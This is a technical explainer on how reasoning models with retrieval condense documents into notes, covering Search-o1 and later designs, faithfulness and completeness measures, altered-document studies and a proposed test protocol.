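# Condensing Retrieved Documents Inside a Reasoning Model: How Faithful the Result Is and How to Check It

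## How does a reasoning model condense documents, and when is the result faithful?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are well-known early examples. Without retrieved documents, such a model relies on model memory, which is what it retained from its training data (papers often call this "parametric knowledge"). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine or database fetches documents, and the model answers with their text in its input.

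In plain RAG, the system searches once, using the user's question as the query, before the model starts. This works well for a question that depends on one fact. A long chain of reasoning requires different facts at different points, and nobody can list them all in advance, so many newer systems let the model search while it reasons and continue from the results.

In many of these systems, a separate model call, the condensing step, reads the documents and writes a shorter text, the condensed note. Only this note enters the main reasoning. The note may contain an unsupported statement, which is one that no document backs (many papers call this a hallucination), or it may omit a condition that the documents attach to a finding. In either case, the model can't correct the note during the main reasoning because it no longer has the documents.

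### Why systems condense what they retrieve

*Search-o1*, which appeared in January 2025, made this arrangement widely known. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for condensing. First, web pages are long and repetitive, and pasting them into a chain of reasoning can disrupt it and add noise. Second, reasoning models tend to read long documents poorly, which Li and colleagues attribute to training that concentrates on hard reasoning problems and erodes more general skills.

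Another reason to condense is to save computing time and memory. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RECON* that every search adds another block of text to the model's input, so the input, computing time and memory use all grow roughly in line with the number of searches. Eventually the text no longer fits in the model's context window, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once. In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at how the search agent WebSailor-7B, whose window holds about 32,000 tokens, performed on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The questions it solved mostly fitted in the window, while its failed attempts often ran past the limit. For comparison, the page-reading tool described in *CORE* (2026) accepts up to 95,000 tokens from a single document.

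### How Search-o1 works, step by step

Search-o1 involves no new training. It consists of instructions to an existing reasoning model and some software around it. The main experiments use QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team. One search goes as follows.

1. While reasoning, the model comes to something it is unsure of and writes a search query between two special markers.
2. The software detects the closing marker, pauses the reasoning and extracts the query.
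3. The software sends the query to the Bing search service and collects the top ten results.
4. A separate call goes to the same model. Its input holds the reasoning so far, the query and the retrieved pages.
5. In that call the model writes an analysis of the pages and then, under the heading "Final Information", a short note.
6. The software cuts out the note and inserts it into the paused reasoning, between markers that label it as a search result. The analysis and the pages stay behind, and the reasoning resumes.

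Li and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 the Reason-in-Documents module, and they describe it with two probability expressions. Let R stand for the reasoning so far, q for the query, D for the documents, A for the analysis and N for the note. A language model produces one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on the text before it, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

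P(A | R, q, D) = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, R, q, D)

P(N | A, R, q) = ∏ₜ P(Nₜ | N₁ … Nₜ₋₁, A, R, q)

The expression for the analysis includes the documents D, but the expression for the note does not. Taken literally, this means the model writes the note only from its analysis and earlier reasoning. However, the algorithm that Li and colleagues print generates the analysis and note together in a single call. The documents remain in the input throughout that call, so they can still shape the note directly.

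The main reasoning does not use the documents D directly. The rest of the chain depends only on the task instruction, the question, the reasoning so far and the notes, so whatever a note leaves out is lost unless the model searches again. The earlier reasoning R appears in both expressions above. This is deliberate, since the note has to fit the point where the reasoning stopped, but it also means that a guess in R can end up in the note, which the model will then receive as a search result.

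The prompt for the condensing call requires the model to write only "No helpful information found" when pages do not help. This gives the model an alternative to padding the note with guesses, though the model itself judges when the rule applies. The prompt also calls for accurate and relevant information, but it has no rule about marking the model's own deductions or keeping conditions and exceptions. Its stated objective is to extract information and "seamlessly integrate this information into the Previous Reasoning Steps" to continue reasoning about the original question, so a model that follows it will do more than summarise.

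### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues compared Search-o1 with the same model reasoning without search, and with an agent that searches while reasoning but does not condense the documents it retrieves. The scores are percentages of correct answers. In the last six rows, correctness is judged by exact match to the reference answer.

| Benchmark | No search | Agent without condensing | Search-o1 |
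|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.1 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| MATH500 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics contest) | 82.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 61.5 | 65.4 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 29.7 | 18.9 | 32.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 20.4 | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| Natural Questions | 23.0 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA | 53.8 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
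| HotpotQA | 25.4 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.4 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| MuSiQue | 9.0 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Bamboogle | 38.4 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Search-o1 scores higher in most rows, by small margins. The GPQA set has 198 questions, so the gap between 61.6 and 63.6 is four questions: one in physics, one in chemistry and two in biology. Scores are tied on the two contest sets. Search-o1 does worse on easy programming problems and slightly worse on 2WikiMultihopQA. On TriviaQA it beats the agent, but plain RAG with a single search beats both, at 65.6.

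Condensing made the largest difference in programming. Over all 112 problems, the agent without condensing solved 26.8%, while Search-o1 and the model with no search each solved 33.0%. Condensing therefore undid the harm from raw web pages but brought no improvement over not searching.

The paper's summary overstates the gain over the agent. Li and colleagues report average gains across the science, mathematics and programming sets of 4.7% over the agent and 3.1% over reasoning without search, but their scores work out to about 3% over the agent and 4.7% over reasoning without search.

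The version published in November 2025 adds two more reasoning models, Sky-T1-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With both, Li and colleagues found that Search-o1 beat the agent on all four benchmarks they ran, by 0.6 to 3.3 points, so its advantage holds for more than one model of this size. Search-o1 may do less well with smaller models. *Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with a 3-billion-parameter model, Search-o1 averaged 25.5% over seven question sets, below plain RAG at 27.0%.

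These results don't isolate the effect of condensing, because the agent in the middle column differs from Search-o1 in other ways. The agent receives ten short snippets and chooses which pages to open in full, while Search-o1 condenses its retrieved documents without the main reasoning choosing among them. The two systems can therefore work from different text, and a bad choice of page by the agent makes condensing look more beneficial than it is. Search-o1 also uses extra computation to write an analysis before each note. Whenever a retrieval method failed to produce an answer, Li and colleagues substituted the answer from reasoning without search, so a score may include questions where the notes played no part. A clean ablation, an experiment that removes one component and holds everything else fixed, would give the main reasoning the same pages for the same queries, once raw and once condensed.

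Even a clean ablation would measure the quality of the answers, not the faithfulness of the notes. Li and colleagues do not report how often the notes match the pages behind them, in either the main text or the appendix, and the limitations they list concern other tools, further training and images. From three sample runs in the appendix, they conclude that the notes are coherent and meet the needs of the reasoning. Readers cannot check these notes against their sources because the samples include the queries and the notes but not the pages.

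Each sample contains a note with material that seems to come from the question or the earlier reasoning. In one run, the question is whether the bands Goo Goo Dolls and Echosmith formed in the same city. An early note gives Buffalo, New York, as the city where the Goo Goo Dolls formed. After a later search about Echosmith alone, the note describes an "initial confusion" over whether Echosmith formed in Chino, California, or in Buffalo, and reports that several recent sources have resolved it in favour of Los Angeles. A web page is unlikely to have confused Echosmith's origins with Buffalo. The city was in the earlier reasoning and probably came from there. The final answer, that the cities differ, was still correct.

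### Later designs

Systems since Search-o1 have changed which model writes the note, what that model receives and what remains available afterwards. Each choice affects what errors a note can contain and how easy those errors are to detect.

RECON uses a separate, smaller model to condense documents. Xu and colleagues first trained a general model with 3 billion parameters to pick the relevant passage out of ten, then trained it to imitate about 1.5 million summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They kept this model unchanged while they trained the search agent that used its notes. Each training summary had one of six aims: factual correctness, completeness, coverage, coherence, clarity or logicality. An operator can choose among the six when running the system. Xu and colleagues chose clarity for all their experiments because it gave the shortest notes, averaging 581 characters against 593 to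 1,006 for the others. The better answers they report over the underlying agent therefore come from a setting aimed at neither factual correctness nor completeness. The training also had the small model imitate any unsupported statements left in GPT-4o-mini's summaries.

AutoRefine, the system of Shi and colleagues, condenses documents within the main chain of reasoning instead of in a separate call. After each search, the model receives three documents and writes a marked "refine" passage. Training reinforces this partly by rewarding refine passages that contain the right answer. The documents stay in the chain, so later steps can still draw on them directly, and an omission in the refine passage does less damage than one in a Search-o1 note. However, keeping the raw text makes the chain longer.

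A third approach condenses each page separately, guided by a stated goal. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) introduces an open model for deep research, which takes many rounds of searching and reading. To read a page, the model calls a tool, specifying the page and the information to look for. According to the tool description in *CORE*, the tool returns the relevant evidence from the page and a summary of what that evidence contributes to the goal.

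This pattern has become common. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) includes a full prompt that follows it, with three fields: a rationale for why the content is relevant, the evidence as verbatim or minimally edited excerpts, and a short summary built from the evidence. The prompt in *G-ReAct* (2026) is nearly the same. *QUEST* (2026) uses a lightweight model for the extraction, while *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) has the main model do it in at most five sentences and instructs it to say so briefly when a page holds nothing relevant to the goal.

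The separate evidence field makes a note easier to check. The evidence is extractive, meaning it is copied word for word, while the summary is abstractive, meaning it is written in new sentences. Anyone can search the page for a copied sentence, but a new sentence has to be compared with the page for meaning. Allowing the evidence to be "minimally edited" weakens this guarantee somewhat, since deleting a single "only" counts as a minimal edit and can change the meaning. Some systems also omit the evidence field. When the evaluation in *RE-TRAC* (2026) used models from the GLM family, the tool returned only a summary.

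Page-by-page extraction also changes the input. The prompts in *Search More, Think Less*, *G-ReAct* and *SimpleSearch-VL* supply the page and the goal, but not the earlier reasoning that Search-o1 supplies. That reasoning, which is probably how Buffalo got into the Echosmith note, can then affect the extraction only through assumptions the model builds into its wording of the goal. The goal's wording also matters more. If the goal is to find a relapse rate and it doesn't mention who was in the trial, little in the prompt would lead the extracting model to keep that detail.

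ReSum condenses on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues let the agent search and read as usual until its history nearly fills the context window. A summary tool then reads the entire history, including the model's own thoughts, and summarises the evidence so far. The agent restarts with only the question and that summary, and the cycle can repeat many times. Since the page-reading tool already extracts evidence from each page, a fact may be condensed two or more times before the agent answers. The summary can again come from a separate model or from the agent itself. *ContextPilot* (2026) compares ReSum, which uses an external summariser, with SUPO, in which the agent's own model writes the summaries and learns to improve them during training.

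The choice of summariser has a large effect on results. Wu and colleagues found that the small agent WebSailor-3B scored 25.6% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, without summaries, 27.5% with summaries by Qwen3-30B and 40.5% with summaries by GPT-OSS-120B. Summaries still help with a longer context window, but less. For the Tongyi model on BrowseComp, they raised accuracy from 27.7% to 34.5% with a window of 32,000 tokens, and from 42.2% to 44.5% with 128,000.

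### Faithful, factually correct and complete

Higher accuracy means that a note was useful, but a useful note may not be a good account of its sources, so the two qualities need separate terms.

A note is faithful when the documents it condenses support every statement in it, even if those documents are wrong. It is factually correct when its statements are true, whether or not the documents support them. It is complete when it keeps all the evidence in the documents that the question requires, including conditions and exceptions.

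A note can have any of these qualities without the others. Suppose a web page gives a city's population from an old census. A note that copies the figure is faithful to the page but wrong about the city today. If the model substitutes a newer figure from memory, the note may become correct, but it is no longer faithful. The second note may well be better for the immediate answer, but the reasoning model receives it as a search result, so a figure from the model's memory looks like independent evidence. If that figure is wrong, the search appears to confirm the mistake when it should have exposed it.

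Faithfulness and completeness, defined this way, are all-or-nothing. To compare notes that fall short, researchers split the text into claims, single statements small enough for a reader to judge each one supported or not on its own, and count them:

precision = claims in the note that the documents support ÷ all claims in the note

recall = required source claims that the note keeps ÷ all required source claims

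Precision measures faithfulness and recall measures completeness. The usual test of support is entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A checker is any automatic method that tests for support, including a language model used as a judge.

Precision or recall alone is easy to inflate. A note that copies whole documents has full recall but condenses nothing, and a note with one safe sentence can have full precision but be useless. The fixed reply "No helpful information found" makes no claim about the subject, so its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero). If the pages did contain something needed to answer the question, the reply has zero recall and is also a false statement about the pages.

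### A worked example

In an invented example, a model is researching how well a treatment prevents relapse and finds a report of a 2024 trial. The report contains four claims needed to answer the question, but the model's condensed note contains three claims, one of which is not in the report.

| Claim | In the source | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| The trial had 212 adults | yes | yes |
| Relapse fell from 31% to 22% | yes | yes |
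| The fall occurred only among those who finished a first course | yes | no |
| The authors call the result preliminary | yes | no |
| The treatment has approval in Europe | no | yes |

The note keeps two of the four required claims, so recall is 2/4, or 50%.

Precision depends on how strictly the reader compares the note with the source. The source supports the size of the trial but does not mention the European approval, so the approval counts against the note even if it is true and the model remembered it correctly from training. A lenient reader accepts the third claim, the fall in relapse, because the source gives the same two percentages, and precision is 2/3. A strict reader rejects that claim because the source reports the fall for people who finished a first course, which does not entail the note's unrestricted version, and precision drops to 1/3.

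A simple calculation supports the strict reading. Suppose that 140 of the 212 adults finished the first course and that relapse among the other 72 stayed at 31%. The relapse rate for all 212 would then be about 25%, a fall of six points instead of nine. A model that reasons from the note would overstate the benefit by half, even though both percentages in the note appear in the source.

The score also depends on how the text is split into claims. In the table, the fall in relapse and its condition are separate claims, so the note gets credit in recall for the fall. It would be just as reasonable to combine them into one claim, that relapse fell from 31% to 22% among those who finished a first course. The source would then have three required claims, of which the note fully keeps only the size of the trial, and recall would be 1/3. A score therefore means little without the rules for splitting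 and judging claims.

### Why deductions are hard to classify

The trial note contains only statements that a reader can look for in the source. Notes from Search-o1 often contain conclusions as well, since the model is prompted to continue reasoning. Some of these conclusions are harmless because they follow from the source. For example, if a source gives rates of 31% and 22%, a note can faithfully report a fall of nine percentage points.

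Others are much harder to place, as in one of the sample runs in the Search-o1 appendix. The question is how many carbon atoms the last product has in a chain of chemical reactions that starts from trans-cinnamaldehyde. The model searched for the reaction of a Grignard reagent (a compound that attaches a carbon group to another molecule) with an aldehyde. The note begins with the general chemistry, which a web page could well contain. It then applies that chemistry to the question, adding one carbon atom to nine to get ten in product 1. Its conclusion that product 3 should also have ten rests on the assumption that the remaining steps neither add nor remove carbon. The right answer is eleven, because the last step adds another carbon atom.

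If a checker compares the note with the web pages alone, the count for product 1 probably has no support, since a page on Grignard reactions in general need not mention this compound. If the checker also uses the question, the count follows, given some ordinary chemistry. The count for product 3 is worse because it rests on a false assumption, but the note states that assumption openly, and the conditional sentence "if no step changes the carbon count, product 3 has ten" is true. A checker that splits the note into short claims may separate the conclusion from the condition that made it defensible.

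No single rule for judging the model's deductions works well in every case. If every deduction counts as unsupported, the model is penalised for doing what its prompt asked, and correct arithmetic is treated the same as invented claims. If a deduction is accepted whenever it follows from the documents plus the earlier reasoning, a mistake in that reasoning can count as its own support. If it is accepted whenever it follows from the documents plus general knowledge, someone must decide what counts as general knowledge in organic chemistry.

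Search-o1 makes the judgement even harder because it leaves out the analysis behind the note's conclusion. The main reasoning receives one paragraph, labelled as a search result, in which facts from a page and the model's own inferences look alike. In this run, the model still worked through the final reaction, added the missing carbon atom and answered eleven.

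## Does the model write what the documents say or what it already believes?

The Search-o1 notes about Echosmith and trans-cinnamaldehyde mix facts that a web page could well contain with material that probably came from elsewhere. Such material can come from the model's memory or from the earlier reasoning in the condensing prompt. While condensing, the model may replace a fact in the documents with the version it learned in training, or keep the documents' facts and add others from memory. It may also present a guess from the earlier reasoning as a search result, as it probably did with Buffalo.

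Ordinary use rarely exposes either problem, because documents and memory usually agree. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty while building *ECoRAG*, which picks useful sentences out of retrieved documents. GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the right answer to 64.8% of TriviaQA questions with no documents and to 65.3% with the selected sentences. A correct answer on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model used the text. For this reason, Jeong and colleagues count a sentence as strong evidence for an answer only if the model fails without it and succeeds with it.

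### Altered documents

Another way to tell whether a note draws on the document or on the model's prior knowledge is to make the two disagree. In an altered-document test, the tester picks a fact the model knows, changes it in the document, has the model condense the altered document, and checks which version the note contains. If the document has been changed to give France as Einstein's birthplace, a note that gives Germany is factually correct but unfaithful.

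No published test of this kind appears to exist for text notes written for a query. *EffComp* (2026) reports rates of unsupported output of 34% and 53% for two text-writing compressors, but it used unaltered documents, so the figures don't show how much of that output came from memory. The closest evidence comes from two related tasks, answering questions from altered documents and compressing altered documents into numerical vectors.

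In early question-answering experiments, researchers swapped single words in passages, and models often ignored the change. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that this was because the editing was clumsy. If London replaces Washington D.C. in a passage about the capital of the USA, the passage still mentions the Washington Monument, which points to the old answer.

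To build their own dataset, ConflictQA, Xie and colleagues first asked each model, without documents, for its answer and some supporting background. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer. They kept an item only if each passage entailed its answer and the model repeated its original answer after reading its own background text. When given only two passages, both contradicting its original answer, ChatGPT chose that answer over the passages' answer 3.7% of the time on questions about individual entities, and GPT-4 did so 8.9% of the time.

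Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *FaithEval*. Their counterfactual test has about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with a long invented context. In one context, wood is magnetic, and this is why a branch floats. The model is told to use only the context. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without any context, but gave the answer supported by the altered context only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a subset of the test.

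The different kinds of question may partly explain why the two results differ. ConflictQA asks about things like the producer of a film, while FaithEval contradicts grade-school science. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had stuck to its memory, and most involved either common sense that is hard to override or a passage that didn't clearly conflict with that memory. Overwriting is therefore probably most likely where a document contradicts something very well known. That would include a new finding that overturns a textbook one, which a person might want a search to find.

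Larger models aren't reliably more faithful to the documents. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists FaithEval scores for 17 models and concludes that more powerful models often do worse. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.5%, the 70B version 55.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo 41.2%. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 73.9%, and Command R+, which scored higher than the smaller Command R. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would score.

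### CoFiBench: altered facts in compressed vectors

*When Less is More* (2026) extends the altered-document test to compression. Its benchmark, CoFiBench, uses pairs of models, each made up of a compressor and a decoder. The compressor turns each block of 256 tokens into numerical vectors (64 at 4-fold compression, 16 at 16-fold and 4 at 64-fold), and the decoder tries to reproduce the original text from them.

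The researchers trained nine compressors, from 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, at all three rates, and used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama decoder throughout the main experiments. They compressed 598 altered passages from FaithEval and 1,356 from ConflictQA, with one question about each altered fact. The possible answers included the passage's version and familiar alternatives. Overwriting accuracy is the share of answers that match the passage, so higher is better. These are the results at 16-fold compression:

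| Compressor | FaithEval | ConflictQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Size makes little difference among the small models, but the largest do clearly worse. This decline hardly shows in BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap. The text rebuilt from the vectors scores 0.86 with the 4B Qwen compressor and 0.85 with the 32B one. Changing one word, such as "white" to "red" before "strawberry", barely affects the overlap.

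A possible explanation is the researchers' finding that larger compressors spread information over more directions in the vector space, which may leave familiar alternatives close to the unusual fact in the passage. Trimming the weakest directions from the 8B compressor's vectors raised its ConflictQA score from 0.893 to 0.910, but heavier trimming lowered it to 0.780 or lower. The link is suggestive, and the paper presents it as a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

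The gap is wider than it would be on the full question set because the researchers dropped every overwriting question that all five Qwen3 compressors handled well at 16-fold compression, leaving an unusually hard set. For example, if the 4B compressor leads by 16 points on 100 questions, adding back 100 questions that both compressors get right would halve its lead to 8 points.

The decoder matters too. When each compressor worked with a Qwen3 decoder of its own size, the 4B pair scored 0.66 on FaithEval and 0.81 on ConflictQA, and the 32B pair scored 0.63 and 0.74. The 32B pair still did worse, but by 3 and 7 points instead of 10 and 22. All sizes used the same training recipe, which may have suited the smaller models better.

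The more important difference from condensed notes is that these compressors write vectors instead of text. A model that writes a text note can copy the word "France" straight from the page. A vector compressor has to encode the word among many others, and a decoder with a memory of its own has to recover it, so a more familiar word can replace it at either step. The vector compressor also gets no question and has to preserve everything, while a condensing step selects and rewords for a purpose. CoFiBench therefore gives no error rate for text notes, but it does give a reason to test large condensing models instead of assuming that they are more faithful. ReSum got better answers with a larger summariser, but this doesn't settle the question because the answers measure how useful the summaries were.

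### A control without document content

A compressed document may improve a model's answers for reasons other than its content. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests this on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, by training a small module to pass a vector to an unchanged language model. One version of the module received a vector made from the relevant passages, while a control version received the same unrelated input for every paper.

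The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with an accepted answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The document version scored 19.98 and the constant version 12.54. Setting the module's output to zero reduced both scores to 6.82. The document version's score therefore fell by about 13 points, but nearly 6 of those can be gained with a module that contains no facts from any paper, perhaps because it steers the model towards the right kind of answer. The other 7 or so depended on document content.

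Oh and colleagues also tested xRAG, which compresses a passage into a single vector, with passages that belonged to other questions. On TriviaQA, F1 was 19.38 with no passage, 24.78 with another question's passage and 29.88 with the right one. But the share of outputs that contained an accepted answer was 57.0% with no passage, 56.5% with another question's passage and 65.7% with the right one. The wrong passages seem to have changed how the model phrased its answers without helping it answer more questions correctly.

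Another of their experiments comes close to an altered-document test. In NASA articles, they replaced a word that appears more than once and had the model predict a later occurrence from the compressed earlier text. Accuracy fell from 47.56% on the original words to 0.23% on the replacements. A module with constant input did about as well on the original words, so the model had probably guessed many of them from nearby text. The replacements were also harder to predict in general, so not all of the drop can be attributed to overwriting. Still, the result shows that a model may score well on unaltered text while using little of the compressed document.

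### When the documents hold no answer

A model can also use its memory to fill a gap in the documents. FaithEval includes 2,400 questions whose contexts are on the right subject but lack the detail needed to answer them. For example, one context gives commuting figures for Dallas in 2015, but the question is about 2009. Ming and colleagues told the models to answer "unknown" in such cases, much as the model in Search-o1 is instructed to write "No helpful information found".

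Models often failed to follow the instruction. Depending on the model, accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original, answerable contexts. Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%. Larger models in the same family did better on this test, unlike on the counterfactual test, so a model's tendency to fill gaps can't be inferred from its tendency to overwrite facts. Step-by-step reasoning helped, but even the best model reached only 71.8%.

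Stricter instructions can also reduce accuracy. In FaithEval's third task, two documents contradict each other and the model should answer "conflict". When Ming and colleagues added the instruction for this task to ordinary contexts without a contradiction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. Both tasks are still used, for example in *Thomson* (2026), which relates them to legal work with incomplete or contradictory case files.

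An answer that the documents don't support can come from irrelevant text in them as well as from the model's memory. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT only one irrelevant passage, it expressed uncertainty 72.0% of the time, gave its remembered answer 9.8% of the time and picked an irrelevant answer 18.2% of the time. Llama2-7B picked an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests for the use of memory by pairing a sufficient context with an insufficient one and sorting the responses into abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers. A correct answer from an insufficient context suggests that the model relied on memory.

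### Guesses from the earlier reasoning

The evidence for the second route is thinner. No published experiment appears to have run the same condensing step with and without the earlier reasoning and compared the notes. The closest comparison is another part of Xie and colleagues' work, where they put the model's own background text into the prompt next to the contrary passages. The table shows how often the model chose its remembered answer over the contrary one.

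| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two contrary | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One of its own, two contrary | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One of its own, one contrary | 43.0% | 65.4% |

Given one passage in its own words that supported its remembered answer and two passages that contradicted it, GPT-4 chose the remembered answer half the time. A model condensing documents also sees its own text, in the form of earlier reasoning, so it could favor its memory in a similar way. The analogy is loose, though, because Xie and colleagues presented the passage as evidence rather than unfinished reasoning and asked for a multiple-choice answer rather than a note. The passage also restated what the model already remembered, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the prompt from that of memory.

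The order of the passages also mattered, at least for some models. Llama2-7B gave its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when the contrary passage came first. The note may therefore depend on where the condensing prompt places the earlier reasoning.

### The case for using memory

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) accepts added knowledge in a summary as long as it is true. Training can also unintentionally encourage such additions. To train the text compressor in *RECOMP* (2023), researchers had GPT-3.5 write several summaries of the same documents and kept the one that led to the best performance on the task. This method could favor a summary that includes a correct fact from memory over a strictly faithful one.

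The method called FaviComp blends in memory on purpose. Jung, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity-Aware Evidence Compression for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the idea that a model makes better use of text it finds predictable. Two models write the summary together, one token at a time. The compressor receives the question and the documents. The target model, which will later answer the question, receives only the question. The next token is the word w with the highest value of

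α · log P_target(w | question, summary so far) + (1 − α) · log P_compressor(w | question, documents, summary so far)

The weight α sets how much the target model influences the result. At 0 the result is an ordinary summary, and at 1 it comes from memory alone. Jung and colleagues use 0.5, which is equivalent to picking the word with the largest product of the two probabilities.

They argue that this draws on memory only when necessary, for instance when the compressor is uncertain. But the formula doesn't check whether the documents contain the answer. Suppose the documents date a magazine to 1988, and treat each year as a single token. The compressor gives 1988 a probability of 0.6 and 1992 a probability of 0.1, while the target model gives them 0.05 and 0.8. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.03 for 1988 and 0.08 for 1992, so 1992 goes into the summary, even though the compressor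 rated 1988 six times as likely.

With Llama 3 8B as the target model, replacing ordinary summaries with FaviComp raised answer accuracy from 30.1% to 33.0% on HotpotQA, from 25.7% to 29.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 7.7% to 10.8% on MuSiQue. On these multi-document benchmarks, FaviComp beat the strongest alternatives when the retrieved documents lacked the answer and did about as well when the documents contained it. But with Mixtral as the target, it scored 43.6% on Natural Questions, compared with 46.3% for the uncondensed documents.

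One of Jung and colleagues' own examples shows a FaviComp summary adding a date that isn't in the retrieved documents. The question is whether *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* or *Skeptic* came out first. The documents date the *Chronicle* to 1988 and don't mention *Skeptic*. An ordinary summary mentions a third magazine, *Philanthropy*, which the target model wrongly picks. The FaviComp summary dates the *Chronicle* to 1988 and *Skeptic* to 1992, and the target model answers correctly.

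Both dates appear in the same sentence, but only the first has a source in the documents, and nothing in the sentence marks the second as unsupported. The second date also gives the target model no new information, since it came from that model's own memory. Jung and colleagues colour the words in their examples according to which model ranked them first, and a working system could keep a similar record. Even then, the origin of a word that both models ranked first would be unclear.

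### A protocol for a text-condensing step

The missing experiment on text notes would not be hard to run. It needs, say, 100 questions that the model answers consistently without documents, and a page for each that gives the same answer. Suppose one question is when a certain bridge opened, and both the page and the model's memory give 1932. The tester prepares three versions of the page:

- the original, with 1932;
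- an altered version, with 1947 in every place and no leftover clues to the old date;
- an "empty" version, with the date and all clues to it removed but the rest intact.

*Context-DPO* (2024) builds altered passages by having a model write a factual passage and then replacing the answer in it. This keeps the rest of the text natural, but someone still has to check it for clues like the Washington Monument.

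Each version then goes through the condensing step twice, once without earlier reasoning and once with a passage of reasoning that contains a wrong guess, 1938. The guess has to differ from both other years. If it were 1932, that year could appear in a note because of the model's memory or because of the reasoning, and there would be no way to tell which. The query stays the same throughout and contains none of the three years.

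The invented results below count the notes that contain each answer, with the bridge's dates standing in for all 100 questions.

| Page | Earlier reasoning | 1932 (memory) | 1947 (altered page) | 1938 (guess) | No year, or another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 96 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Original | yes | 89 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Altered | no | 14 | 80 | 0 | 6 |
| Altered | yes | 12 | 66 | 17 | 5 |
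| Empty | no | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Empty | yes | 15 | 0 | 37 | 48 |

The excellent result in the first row is weak evidence that the model follows the page, because the page and the model's memory agree. In the third row, the model replaced the page's fact with one from memory in 14 notes. In the fourth, it used the guess in the reasoning instead of the page's date in many notes that would otherwise have been faithful. The last two rows show that the model used memory and the guess more often when the page left the fact out. It filled the gap from memory in 25 notes and, when the reasoning was present, with the guess in 37.

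If the altered pages gave 98 faithful notes but the empty ones still gave 25 from memory, the model would be filling gaps without overwriting facts. If most errors on altered pages fell in the last column, the likely cause would be careless reading or omission, not memory. If the reasoning made no difference in any row, that would rule out the second route, at least for that prompt. Notes that give the page's date and add that other sources have 1932 need a separate count, because they distinguish the page's evidence from the doubt about it.

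Two further controls make the results easier to interpret. One uses reasoning of the same length with no guess in it, to test whether the guess or just the longer prompt made the notes less faithful. The other uses a page that belongs to another question, as in Oh and colleagues' experiment, to show what the model writes when the page contains nothing useful. Sample size also matters, because 14 overwritten notes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 22%.

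The choice of questions can shift the results even more. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 both its own passage and one that contradicted it, the model chose the remembered answer about 80% of the time for the most popular entities, compared with 65% on average. The test set should therefore mix famous and obscure subjects. It could also include invented entities, as KEEP-Bench does. A model can't remember facts about something that doesn't exist, so any unsupported detail in notes about an invented entity must come from the earlier reasoning, a misreading or a new guess.

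## What gets lost or changed when documents are shortened?

A condensed note can mislead even if the model adds nothing from memory. In the invented examples below, each note uses only material from its source, a report on dams.

| Change | Report | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | The dam is safe at water levels below 40 metres. | The dam is safe. |
| Lost date and number | Inspectors measured a leak of 3 litres a minute in 2019. | Inspectors measured a leak. |
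| Swapped roles | The ministry blamed the contractor for the leak. | The contractor blamed the ministry for the leak. |
| Missing minority finding | Four surveys found sound concrete. A fifth found cracks. | Four surveys found sound concrete. |
| Merged names | The Upper Arden dam opened in 1932 and the Lower Arden dam in 1958. | Records give both 1932 and 1958 as the opening year of the Arden dam. |
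| Lost caution | New sensors may have cut repair costs at one site. | New sensors cut repair costs. |

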